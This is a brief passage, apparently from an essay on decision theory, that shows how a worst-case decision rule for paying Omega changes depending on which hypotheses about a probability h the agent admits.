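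The worst-case rule also leaves the agent to decide which hypotheses to admit. If it admits every value of *h* up to 99%, it pays Omega, because the worst expected result of paying is a gain of $1. If it admits every value up to 100%, the worst expected result is a loss of $100, so it refuses.
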